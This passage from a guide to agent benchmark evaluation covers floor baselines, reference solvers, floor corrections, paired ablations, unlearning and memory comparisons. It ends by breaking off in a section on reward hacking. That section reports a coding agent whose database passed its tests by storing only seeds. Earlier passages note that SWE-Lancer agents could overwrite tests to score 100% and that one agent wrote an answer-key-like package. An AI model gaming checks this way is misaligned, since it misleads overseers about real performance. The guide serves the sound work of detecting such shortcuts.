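| Restricted | Works normally but sees nothing from the earlier session | Fails | The agreed detail is available elsewhere |
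| Reference solver | Issues the agreed refund | Passes | The task is impossible or the grader is wrong |

The do-nothing run and a scripted solver need no model calls, so they cost very little. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, graded each of its 580 coding tasks once with a known correct repair and once with no repair. All the correct repairs passed. One task also passed with no repair, so the researchers removed it.

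### The τ-bench airline case

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that read and change a company database. As Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Matter of TASTE*, the benchmark produces a target state by applying a correct sequence of tool calls to the starting database. An agent passes if its own run leaves the database in an equivalent state, whatever tool calls it made.

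When a customer asks for something that the rules forbid, the correct response is to change nothing. The target state is then the same as the starting state, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes. These refusal tasks made up 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, three points lower than the agent that sent empty replies.

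A capable agent can score lower than one that does nothing because it can take actions it shouldn't, such as granting a change it should have refused. Its score also doesn't show which tasks it passed. A score of 35% means it passed 17 or 18 tasks, and in principle all or none of those could have been refusals.

Stronger models had the same trouble. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 public airline tasks with a single scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30%, o3 scored 20% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%. If the same 19 tasks rewarded inaction in that run, DeepSeek R1 failed at least 14 tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing. Failing a refusal task therefore shows that the agent did something it shouldn't have, but passing one is very weak evidence of any skill.

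Zhu and colleagues found another trivial agent that does slightly better. In a few tasks, the grader checks the agent's reply for a piece of database text, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. Combined with the refusal tasks, these bring the floor to 40% for airline and 9.6% for retail, which shows that testing a benchmark with only one trivial agent can understate its floor.

The comparison of databases itself seems sound. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed old τ-bench runs through the official grader. A passing run scored 1, and copies with one corrupted database change or a wrong answer scored 0. Yet an empty run still passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, because they required neither a change nor an answer. (That is slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues reported, perhaps because the two teams counted different things.)

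Later versions corrected part of this. According to Keren and colleagues, τ-bench Verified repaired dozens of invalid tasks. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scores required communication as well as the final database, according to *Think Before You Act* (2026). This should catch a silent agent whenever the customer has to be told something. But Keren and colleagues note that the main score leaves out the checks on actions and communication in most tasks. Even a refusal task with the right target state can still reward silence. Anyone using a later version should therefore run the empty agent again before assuming that it no longer passes any tasks.

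*Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated Indian office and customer-service workflows, uses a more direct remedy. Its support agents must submit a decision and a reason code, and the grader checks both, so an agent that declines without reading the order cannot pass.

### Random and restricted agents

A random agent measures how many tasks can be solved by guessing, provided that its guesses are sensible. An agent that typed random characters would fail almost any task, even one whose answer was easy to guess. *Navital Gym* includes an agent that reads nothing and always gives the most common answer. It solved 13% of the 76 support tasks and 2 of 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant payment system. *Navital Gym* sets 25% as the maximum acceptable share of tasks solved by agents that read nothing.

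Random agents need repeated runs on each task. If a guess passes a task one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of failing, which would hide the fact that the task can be passed by luck. The chance of at least one pass in twenty runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A restricted agent is a harder test for the benchmark because it keeps all its other abilities. The visual questions described earlier, which models answered without images, failed this test. For the notes benchmark, the designer could give a strong model only the later session. If the model issued the right refund, the amount must have been guessable or available somewhere else, perhaps in the order system, and the designer should be able to tell which from the run log. The designer also has to make sure the restriction works. *Navital Gym* automatically checks every task for hidden fields that might reach the agent.

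Designers can also write a script for a particular shortcut they suspect. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, describes rebuilding a laboratory task in which an agent fits curves to peaks in a graphene spectrum and reports a ratio that indicates defects. According to a Korean summary of the guide on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), a script that only read off the peak heights, without fitting curves, got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, a flaw that a do-nothing agent would not have exposed. The team therefore added a check on the fitted values.

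### The reference solver

A reference solver shows that at least one solution exists and that the grader accepts it. The solver should work under the same restrictions as the agents, because one with direct access to the database could pass a task that no agent could complete. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the reference solution for each family of tasks uses only tools that agents can call, and it gets full marks in 10 to 18 calls, within the smallest budget.

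Rerunning the solver later is worthwhile because tasks can break. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, lowering a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

A solver can also pass because it contains information that the task doesn't give agents. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied coding benchmarks that describe a task in words but grade it with tests from the original project. Such a test may require a particular constant or file path that the description never mentions. The reference solution has it because it comes from the same project. When Ding withheld one of these names from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

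In the main benchmark that Ding examined, 25 of the 98 tasks had a test that depended on a name or path that agents could not have inferred. Agents failed the affected parts of these tasks in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged.

Keren and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the solver less information. Their agent receives the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details blanked out, and has to get the missing details by talking to the simulated customer. If it succeeds, the task description probably contains enough information, but a failure doesn't show that the task is unsolvable, because the agent may not have been good enough.

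Even perfect results from the solver and the empty run provide little information about the agent's working conditions. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* gives the example of an agent whose command line runs a different version of Python.

### Wrong answers that look right

A grader can reject an empty solution and still accept a plausible but incorrect one. This happens in SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and others, who found that agents could pass without a correct repair on 7.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, and on 5.2% in SWE-bench Verified. An empty submission would not reveal this problem, because the tests fail when the bug is still there.

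Even these small percentages matter when comparing agents. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary on the blog of Zhu's co-author Daniel Kang, reports that stronger tests changed the ranking of 41% of agents on SWE-bench Lite and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. Presumably many agents' scores were so close that a few wrongly accepted repairs changed their order.

Designers therefore need controls that are nearly right. *AGIBenchmark* includes solutions that each break one requirement, and the grader must fail each solution on exactly that requirement. One such solution acts on information that a later update has replaced. The equivalent in the notes benchmark would be a script that does everything correctly except that it refunds the amount the customer first agreed to, which the customer later changed.

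A grader that rejected everything would also catch every wrong answer, so each faulty control needs a correct counterpart. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026), which tests how agents cope when their instructions or tools change, inserted 48 errors into behaviour that should have stayed the same. The scorer caught all 48 and passed their 48 correct counterparts. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, similarly keeps a test in its grader only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it (Vetto, *ProgramBench Vetted*).

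The guide *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends control submissions for rubrics, the lists of criteria that a person or model uses to grade open-ended work such as business advice. A control submission is work whose proper grade the designer already knows, so a wrong grade exposes a fault in the rubric or the judge. The guide also recommends a pilot with human judges. Model judges need such checks. The one in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A", and accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey of 63 minutes.

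Even a full set of controls can miss a misunderstanding that the task, the solver and the grader share, because the same person often writes all three. For this reason, *AGIBenchmark* treats agreement between its scorer and reference solutions as evidence of internal consistency only.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues collected many of these checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items in three parts:

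- **Task validity (10 items).** These include clearing all data between runs, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and providing a reference solver for every task.
- **Outcome validity (20 items).** These depend on how the grader works. A grader that searches for text, for example, should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer.
- **Reporting (13 items).** These include confidence intervals, known flaws, and the scores of people and of trivial agents.

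The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Eight were published with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The size of the errors, which these counts don't show, varied widely. WebArena overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points, because its tests varied the input's values but not its shape or memory layout. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without solving any task. The team chose popular benchmarks, so less popular ones may be better or worse.

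The checklist also helped during the construction of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One kind of attack makes a site contact a forbidden server. In mock runs, agents passed this part suspiciously often because they could contact the server themselves. Closing that route lowered their success rate by 10%. For another attack, the grader looked for a delay command in the database log without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5%.

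The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, refers evaluators of agents to the checklist.

### Correcting a score for the floor

Suppose that, in the invented notes benchmark, a do-nothing agent passes 10 of the 100 tasks. In these tasks, perhaps, the customer decided in the earlier session not to take a refund after all. The note-keeping agent's 64% then includes some passes that required no notes. If p is the agent's score and c is the floor, the corrected score is

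(p − c)/(1 − c)

which here is (0.64 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.60, or 60%.

The formula assumes that a share c of the tasks is free and that the agent passes all of them. If it passes a share s of the rest, then p = c + (1 − c)s, and solving for s gives the formula. In the example, 50 of the 500 runs are on free tasks. Subtracting them leaves 270 passes in 450 runs, which is again 60%.

This correction assumes that the agent passes everything the floor agent passes, which may not be true. If the note-keeping agent had mistakenly issued refunds in 10 of the 50 free runs, it would have passed 280 of the other 450, or 62%. The assumption clearly fails on τ-bench. With a floor of 38%, Claude Opus 4.1's score of 54% becomes 26%, but GPT-5's 30% becomes −13%, which cannot be a success rate.

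Deleting the affected tasks is better when the floor agent passes the same tasks every time, as a do-nothing agent usually does. The evaluator can then count the tested agent's passes on the remaining tasks without assuming anything about the deleted ones. But refusal tasks test restraint, and without them a benchmark would not penalise an agent that grants every request. It may be best to leave them out of the memory score and report them separately, or to repair them by asking for a reason, as *Navital Gym* does.

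The formula is more useful when the floor comes from guessing that could succeed on any task. If an agent knows the answers to a share s of the tasks and guesses on the rest with success rate c, then p = s + (1 − s)c, which leads to the same correction. This version assumes the agent guesses no better than the floor agent. An agent that could rule out half the options would guess better, so the formula would overestimate s.

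Floors matter most when scores are low. Correcting for a floor of 10% reduces a score of 90% to 89%, but it reduces a score of 20% to 11%. Steunebrink recommends tasks near the limit of what leading agents can do, and an uncorrected floor could account for much of an agent's score on such hard tasks.

### Why a low floor does not prove need

If the do-nothing agent passes no tasks, the tasks require some action, but they might not require memory, planning or whatever else the benchmark is supposed to test. A random agent's failure is similarly weak evidence. The agent might fail a memory task because it never opens the right order, even if the refund amount is written in that order and the task requires no memory.

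The choice of baseline can change what a designer concludes about a benchmark, as the public set of tax tasks in *Navital Gym* shows. A scripted agent that read everything but made two careless mistakes scored 80% on it. Agents that read nothing could have scored zero on the same tasks, and a designer who tried only those agents might have concluded that the tasks required care. Similarly, in Yin and colleagues' household tasks, described earlier, the script that went by the objects' true locations usually failed, but the exploring script nearly always passed.

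The most informative baseline is therefore as strong as possible in every respect except the target skill. One way to build it is to remove a single piece of knowledge from the reference solver. In the notes benchmark, this could be a script that finds the right customer and order and uses the refund tool correctly, but has to work out the amount from the order alone. If the script fails, the cause is almost certainly the missing amount. A strong model without access to the earlier session is also useful, because it may find ways to complete the task that the designer did not think of.

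Even then, the floor is only the best score anyone has achieved so far without the skill. A cleverer agent that also lacks the skill, or the same agent with a larger budget, might score higher. Because the corrected score falls as c rises, a floor that is too low makes the evaluated agent look more skilled than it is. Evaluators should therefore report which agents they used to set the floor and each one's budget.

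## Removing the skill and measuring what is lost

An evaluator can use the agent under test as its own baseline by removing one thing from it, a method called ablation. In a paired ablation, the intact and reduced agents attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and the evaluator compares their results task by task. In the invented notes benchmark, the agent passes 64% of its runs with its notes and 46% without them. Even the lower rate is well above the do-nothing agent's 10%.

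### Running a paired ablation

In the invented example, the company could proceed as follows:

1. State what it will remove and why. Here it removes the contents of the notes file, to find out whether the agent depends on them.
2. Fix everything else, including the tasks, model, prompt, budget and grader.
3. Make the removal. The harness empties the file between sessions, so the agent can still write notes but finds none later.
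4. Run both versions five times on each of the 100 tasks, starting every run from a clean copy of the environment.
5. Search the reduced agent's run logs for anything that should have disappeared.
6. On each task, subtract the reduced agent's pass rate from the intact agent's, then average the differences.

In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out a design for comparing agents with and without written instructions and memory. They hold fixed the model version, sampling settings, output limit, tool versions, input files, task order, grader, and budgets for tokens, time and rounds of action. If a network fault or a crashed program interrupts a run, they repeat or flag it and don't count it as a failure.

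Removal can also be incomplete, because scaffolds keep information in several places. The coding scaffolds in this design load instruction files at the start of every session, and one also reloads the agent's own notes. To turn memory off, Dong and colleagues require a new session and workspace for every run, with no shared history or cache folders. Otherwise a second attempt at a task could draw on the first, and the repeated runs would not be independent.

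The prompt is probably the hardest thing to hold fixed. If the company deleted the notes tool but left an instruction to check the notes, the agent might waste actions calling a missing tool. If the company deleted the instruction too, it would change two things at once. Emptying the notes file avoids both problems, but an agent that finds an empty file may conclude that the customer never agreed to anything. It would be worth testing both deleting the tool and emptying the file, and reporting any difference.

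### The size of the drop and its uncertainty

Suppose the agent passes a task in four of five runs with notes and one of five without. The difference on that task is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With n tasks and a difference of dᵢ on task i, the estimated effect of the removal is the mean difference:

d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

Its standard error is

SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

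In the invented example, the mean difference is 0.64 − 0.46 = 0.18. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40/√100 = 0.04. The 95% confidence interval is 0.18 ± 0.078, or about 10 to 26 percentage points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the company can't tell whether the notes account for success in a tenth of the agent's runs or a quarter.

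Pairing usually narrows this interval. Some tasks are harder than others for both versions, and subtracting within each task removes that shared variation. Suppose each version's pass rates also had a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks. If the company had used different tasks for the two versions, the standard error would have been √(0.40²/100 + 0.40²/100), or about 0.057, and the interval would have run from 7 to 29 points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing outcomes item by item for this reason.

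Treating the 500 runs of each version as 500 independent observations is a common mistake. It would give a standard error of about 0.031 and an interval that is too narrow, because five runs of one task provide less information about tasks in general than single runs of five tasks. Dong and colleagues plan to use the bootstrap, an alternative to the formula. They will draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the mean difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw uses the same tasks for both versions, which preserves the pairing.

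However, their current suite has only four tasks. Drawing four tasks from it with repeats allowed can give only 35 different combinations, ignoring order, so more draws cannot make up for the small number of tasks.

In the invented example, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40. With five runs per version, luck alone would produce at most about 0.31, so notes probably matter much more on some tasks than on others. An average drop of 18 points could hide a small group of tasks that the agent almost never passes without notes.

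### Removing tools, information or knowledge

The simplest method is to remove a tool or a memory store, such as the notes file. An evaluator can also withhold the information, as in the earlier tests that left the images out of visual questions. Without its notes, the agent might still find the agreed refund in the order system. If it passes that way, the task needs the refund amount but not the notes. If the amount is missing everywhere and the agent still passes, the task doesn't need the amount either, perhaps because it is easy to guess.

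Neither method works for something the model learned in training. A model that has memorised an algorithm can still reproduce it after an evaluator removes every file and tool. In principle, the evaluator could train a second model on data that omit the algorithm, but this would be extremely expensive. The cheaper substitute is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact.

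Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using unlearning to test whether models can make discoveries or only recall them. The evaluator would choose a known result, such as a theorem, and make the model unlearn it together with its "forget-closure": paraphrases, supporting lemmas, and chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model would then try to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a set of hidden tests would judge the attempt. Yang reported no experiment, but called for checks that the knowledge was gone and that unrelated abilities had survived.

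In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of the proposal with 20 classic algorithms and three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they first trained the model to decline questions about it. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model as judge, to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm.

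The unlearned model then attempted programming problems that called for the algorithm, with time limits meant to rule out slower methods. It could run code, and when a submission failed, a copy of the same model commented on what went wrong. Each algorithm had eight problem variants and 128 attempts at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint, or a step-by-step explanation.

Before unlearning, two of the three models could solve almost all the problems. Afterward, all three failed to recover the same 9 of the 20 algorithms without hints. The strongest model, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 35.2% without hints and 73.2% with step-by-step explanations, so it had kept much of its ability to write programs.

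The quality of the removal varied. When questioned about Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, the unlearned models still showed some knowledge of it in 18–28% of their answers. Two of them recovered the algorithm without hints in more than half of their attempts, but they may have remembered it rather than worked it out again.

Unlearning also damaged other abilities. Gemma-4-12B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it unlearned how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in undoing some kinds of data compression. Its failure to reinvent that algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it had relied on memory.

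Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a cleaner case because unlearning the same algorithm reduced its mathematics score only from 81.3% to 78.9%. It recovered the algorithm only with a step-by-step explanation, and it always succeeded when given one. The model was therefore almost certainly missing the idea behind the algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent these algorithms, since leftover knowledge can only raise it. But damage to general reasoning lowers the rate, so it isn't a strict limit. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports both problems, concluding that current methods either leave knowledge that prompts can recover or cause general performance to collapse. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a useful check for leftover knowledge, in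 which a model unlearns one set of statements of a scientific claim and is then tested on another set.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder removal that left the models' parameters unchanged but prevented four models from writing tokens related to the algorithm's name. Average success fell by 23.2 points, although the models could still solve most problems at least once. Apparently the name had helped them recall the method. Both approaches require control over the model's parameters or its choice of tokens, so outside evaluators usually can't apply them to closed models.

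### SkillsBench: written instructions with and without

In a much larger experiment, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) withheld written instruction packages like those in *Skill-Venus* from agents. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each package had to apply to a class of problems without containing the answer to any one task, and the task instructions did not specify which packages to use.

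The team tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Each attempted all 87 tasks three times with the packages and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The packages raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

The gain also varied by field. It was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7, with software engineering at 11.6. Li and colleagues suggest that models had learned more about the low-gain fields in training. In one flood-risk task, agents without a package improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of runs. With the package, which described the standard method used by the US Geological Survey, they passed 68.5%. The order of the fields is uncertain because some contain few tasks, including media production,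 which ranked second but has only five.

Scores fell on 13 tasks when packages were available. Li and colleagues examined run logs and found packages that prescribed needlessly heavy procedures or displaced better methods. These problems may well have occurred, but the largest fall was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs in each condition, and chance could produce a fall that large.

The average gain doesn't apply to agent work in general, because reviewers rejected tasks on which packages made no measurable difference, and the packages were of much higher quality than most available online. The published error bars are calculated for each pass rate separately and treat three runs of the same task as independent, so they don't give an interval for the paired gain.

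In a further test, three combinations wrote their own packages before attempting the tasks. They scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points below their results with no packages, while the expert packages had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. It would be easy to conclude that models write harmful instructions, but this test changed more than the source of the instructions:

- **Unopened packages.** In 10 of 12 logs from two of the combinations, the agent never listed, read or mentioned its package. The contents could not have caused those results.
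- **Lost working time.** In the third combination, writing and solving shared one run. On one task, the writing used up the run before the agent could submit a solution.
- **Wrong instructions.** One package stated that measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and applied a conversion that made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The team later changed the grader to accept that interpretation too.)
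- **Leaked details.** In the clearest success, the agent wrote its package inside the environment that the grader would check. The package listed the exact faults to repair, so it was closer to an answer key than to reusable advice.

The third combination also ran at a higher effort setting with packages than without them. That should have helped it, if anything, but it is another difference between the conditions. The result shows that this way of producing packages lowered scores, but it doesn't show how good the instructions were.

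### MemoryArena: active memory against long context

Studies of agent memory often compare two forms of memory, which is a different experiment from removing it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks that each span several sessions, with later parts depending on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and a compatible lens in the next.

The study compared three arrangements. A long-context agent has the full record of earlier sessions in its prompt. A memory agent uses a separate system that selects what to store, condense and return. A retrieval system stores past material in an index and searches it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1-mini, with ranges across five memory agents and four retrieval systems.

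| Task success, GPT-5.1-mini | Tasks | Long context | Memory agents | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel planning | 270 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 221 | 6% | 10–24% | 4–28% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 21% | 11–19% | 18–25% |
| Physics | 20 | 50% | 25–45% | 40–60% |
| Average of the five | | 16% | 12–14% | 17–20% |

On the paper's average, active memory did slightly worse than supplying the whole history (long context). It was slower too, taking 99 to 133 seconds for each part of a task, compared with 74 for long context. Memory agents clearly helped in web search, where records can exceed 120,000 tokens. He et al. write that external memory also helped in formal reasoning, but for this model all five memory agents solved fewer mathematics and physics tasks than long context did.

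The ranking by average score depends on giving 20 physics tasks the same weight as 270 travel tasks. If every task counted equally, long context would score about 4.7% and the memory agents between 4.9% and 9.3%, reversing the order. The results are therefore best read by type of task.

These results don't show whether the tasks need memory. Every agent in the main comparison has access to earlier sessions, and the long-context agent has all the information that the memory agents have to select from. A memory agent could match the long-context agent exactly, even on tasks that no agent could solve without memory.

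*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that replacing an active memory agent with long context in MemoryArena reduced completion from over 80% to roughly 45%, but MemoryArena's results tables contain no such comparison.

### Changed budgets and hidden costs

Removing a skill often changes how many tokens the agent has left for the rest of the task. The note-keeping agent uses tokens to write and read notes. Without notes, it can use those tokens on the refund itself, which may hide part of the loss, or it may run out while searching for information it would otherwise have written down. Giving both versions the same total token budget makes the comparison fair, but the evaluator should also record how many tokens each one used.

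Removing a skill can raise an agent's costs while leaving its score almost unchanged. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen Team, describes a scaffold that operates desktop software, tracking progress, checking the computer before acting and verifying each action afterwards. Removing any one of these mechanisms either lowered accuracy or raised cost. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might have called some of them useless. Rerunning the agent without the skill but with a larger budget can show whether the skill made success possible or only lowered its cost.

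### Sham removals

Removing a skill can cause damage unrelated to that skill, as unlearning did to Gemma's mathematics. Evaluators can check for this with a sham removal, which disturbs the agent in the same way but leaves the target skill intact. Medical trials use sham operations for the same reason. If the sham lowers the score as much as the real removal does, the disturbance probably caused the drop.

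As a sham removal for unlearning, the company or laboratory could make the model forget a different algorithm of similar difficulty and then test it on the original one. A model that had unlearned fast matrix multiplication, for example, should still find shortest paths. Zhao and colleagues relied on hints and general benchmarks instead. The hints usually restored performance, but for Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every connection in a network once, even step-by-step explanations brought the two strongest models to only 4.7% and 13.3%. The explanation may have been hard to follow, or unlearning may have damaged something the explanation could not replace. A sham removal could help distinguish these possibilities.

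In studies that add something, the matching control adds something irrelevant. A package makes the prompt longer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain might come from the extra text rather than the procedures in it. They call for comparisons with random or irrelevant text of the same length. In their data, the longest packages raised scores by just 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for the shorter ones, which hints that length alone doesn't help. But only five tasks had packages that long.

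For the notes benchmark, the company could clear the file between sessions and then restore it, to check that the clearing itself does no harm. It could also replace the notes with equally long notes on an unrelated subject, such as warehouse opening hours. Notes about another customer's refund would be a poor control because the agent might act on them, and the test would then measure the effect of misleading information rather than missing information.

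If the agent scored 64% intact, 46% without its notes and 61% after a sham removal, about 3 of the 18 points lost would be due to the disturbance and 15 to the loss of the notes. The sham version needs as many runs as the other two because its score is also uncertain.

### Ceilings and floors

An ablation can detect a loss only if the original score is high enough to fall. In MemoryArena's travel planning, every setup scored zero, so removing memory could not have lowered the success rate. The tasks might still depend completely on memory, but the ablation could not show this because the agents also fail for other reasons.

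Partial credit can reveal large differences that the success rate hides. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the long-context agent still solved no travel tasks, but its plans satisfied 89% of the constraints on average, compared with 12% and 15% for two memory agents. This doesn't work for every model. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the same tasks with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and all its memory methods scored between 2.6% and 4.0% even with partial credit.

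At the other end of the scale, an agent may pass so comfortably that it can lose some ability without failing. It might take twice as many steps or write a worse explanation, and still leave the correct refund in the database. Ceilings also complicate comparisons between agents, since one that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points. SkillsBench therefore also reports a normalised gain:

g = (score with − score without)/(1 − score without)

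Normalised gain is the share of the available improvement that an agent achieved. With the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points from packages and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7, but GPT-5.5 started from a much higher score. Their normalised gains were closer, at 32.6% and 38.1%.

The formula is the floor correction, with the reduced agent's score as the floor. For the notes agent, it gives a corrected score of 0.18/0.54, or about 33%. The corrected score was 60% with the do-nothing agent as the floor, so the stronger baseline nearly halves the skill's apparent contribution.

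### Substitution and the two-by-two design

An agent may use a skill and still do just as well without it, because something else, such as another package of instructions, takes its place. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents libraries containing the right package for a task along with others. When some of the others closely resembled the right one, agents found it harder to identify, but their success on the tasks remained stable. Opening the right package was neither necessary nor sufficient for a pass, and related packages sometimes provided the help an agent needed. Removing only the right package could therefore understate the value of having instructions at all.

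Memory and instructions can also substitute for each other, since an agent may remember a procedure from earlier work. Dong and colleagues therefore plan to test each package condition with memory on and off. So far they have published the design but no results.

The smallest design of this kind has two parts, each present or absent. Suppose the note-keeping agent can also search old orders, where traces of an agreement sometimes appear. The company could run all four versions, with these invented results:

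| Invented pass rates | With order search | Without order search |
|---|---|---|
| With notes | 64% | 60% |
| Without notes | 46% | 18% |

Removing the notes lowers the score by 18 points, and removing the search lowers it by 4. Removing both lowers it by 46, more than the 22-point sum of the separate losses, because when only one is removed, the other makes up for part of the loss.

This interaction is the effect of notes with search minus their effect without it, or (64 − 46) − (60 − 18) = −24 points. A negative value means the two parts substitute for each other, while a positive value means each is more useful when the other is present, as when an agent needs notes to know which order to look up and a search tool to find it.

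Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because the estimate combines four scores instead of two. If all four are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the standard error is √2 times as large, and the company would need about twice as many tasks for an equally narrow interval. With many possible substitutes, testing every combination becomes impractical. The company can choose which substitutes to test by reading the reduced agent's run logs, which might show, for instance, that it starts searching old orders whenever it finds no notes.

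### What a drop shows about need and use

If an agent still reliably passes a task within the stated limits after the skill is completely removed, the task doesn't need that skill. Failure is weaker evidence that the task does need it, because a different agent might find another way to pass. In the notes benchmark, the 46% pass rate without notes shows that many tasks don't need them. The 18-point drop only makes it plausible that some of the others do.

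A drop in score is better evidence that the agent used the notes. If removing the notes lowers the score and a sham removal has no effect, the notes must have contributed to some of the intact agent's passes, but the comparison doesn't show which ones.

| Result | Evidence about need | Evidence about use |
|---|---|---|
| Score drops, and the sham has no effect | This agent could not fully replace the skill within the budget; another agent might | The skill contributed to some passes |
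| Score drops equally after the sham | None | None |
| No drop, and the logs show the agent ignoring its notes | Tasks that the reduced agent reliably passes don't need notes | The notes were unused |
| No drop, and the logs show the agent acting on its notes | Tasks that the reduced agent reliably passes don't need notes | The notes were probably used but replaceable |
| No drop, with both versions close to zero | None | None |
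| Score rises | The tasks that the reduced agent reliably passes don't need what was removed | The removed part may have misled the agent or wasted its budget |

An agent's score may rise when help is removed because of the form the help took. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, and it passed 59% of runs with no record of earlier work. Giving it cleaned-up records of five successful attempts reduced this to 45%, but giving it a short package distilled from the same records raised it to 75%. An evaluator who removed the records would have seen the score rise, and might have concluded that past experience was useless for these tasks.

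The tasks most likely to need notes are those the intact agent usually passes and the reduced agent never does. Five failures are not enough to be confident about any one of them. An agent with a 45% chance of passing a task would fail all five runs about one time in twenty, so this could happen several times in 100 tasks.

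## Checking whether a pass came from a shortcut

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which coding agents write a database and revise it over many rounds to make it faster. The database was a key-value store, which saves each value under a key and returns it on request. In one run, the speed did not improve for about 12 rounds, then jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the database had stopped storing the values. The test workload computed each value from its key and a small number called a seed, so the agent had written a database that kept only the seeds and recomputed each value on request. Every answer was correct, and the database passed its tests.

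The correctness rule was very strict, since each read had to return exactly the bytes last written. Liu and colleagues had chosen key-value stores partly because this rule seemed hard to evade. The shortcut would also have passed more tests built from the same workload. The reviewer looked at the code only because the gain was implausibly large, so a shortcut that gave a 10% gain might have gone unnoticed.

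Several of the same researchers return to the case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which traces it to two separate faults. Nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the test values were predictable in a way that real data are not. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values in each run, and restarting the database to see whether it still has its data.

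Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, particularly when a model has learned it in training. NIST explains that developers who use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, have to design the tasks carefully or the models will learn unintended solutions. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it may only have found something that raises the score.

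To find out how an agent passed a particular task, an evaluator has to examine the run itself. An ablation measures what a skill contributes across many runs, so it would not have shown that this pass came from a shortcut.

### From exposure to undeserved credit

HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is a method for doing this after the runs have finished. It looks for three links, which the paper names expose, exploit and mislead:

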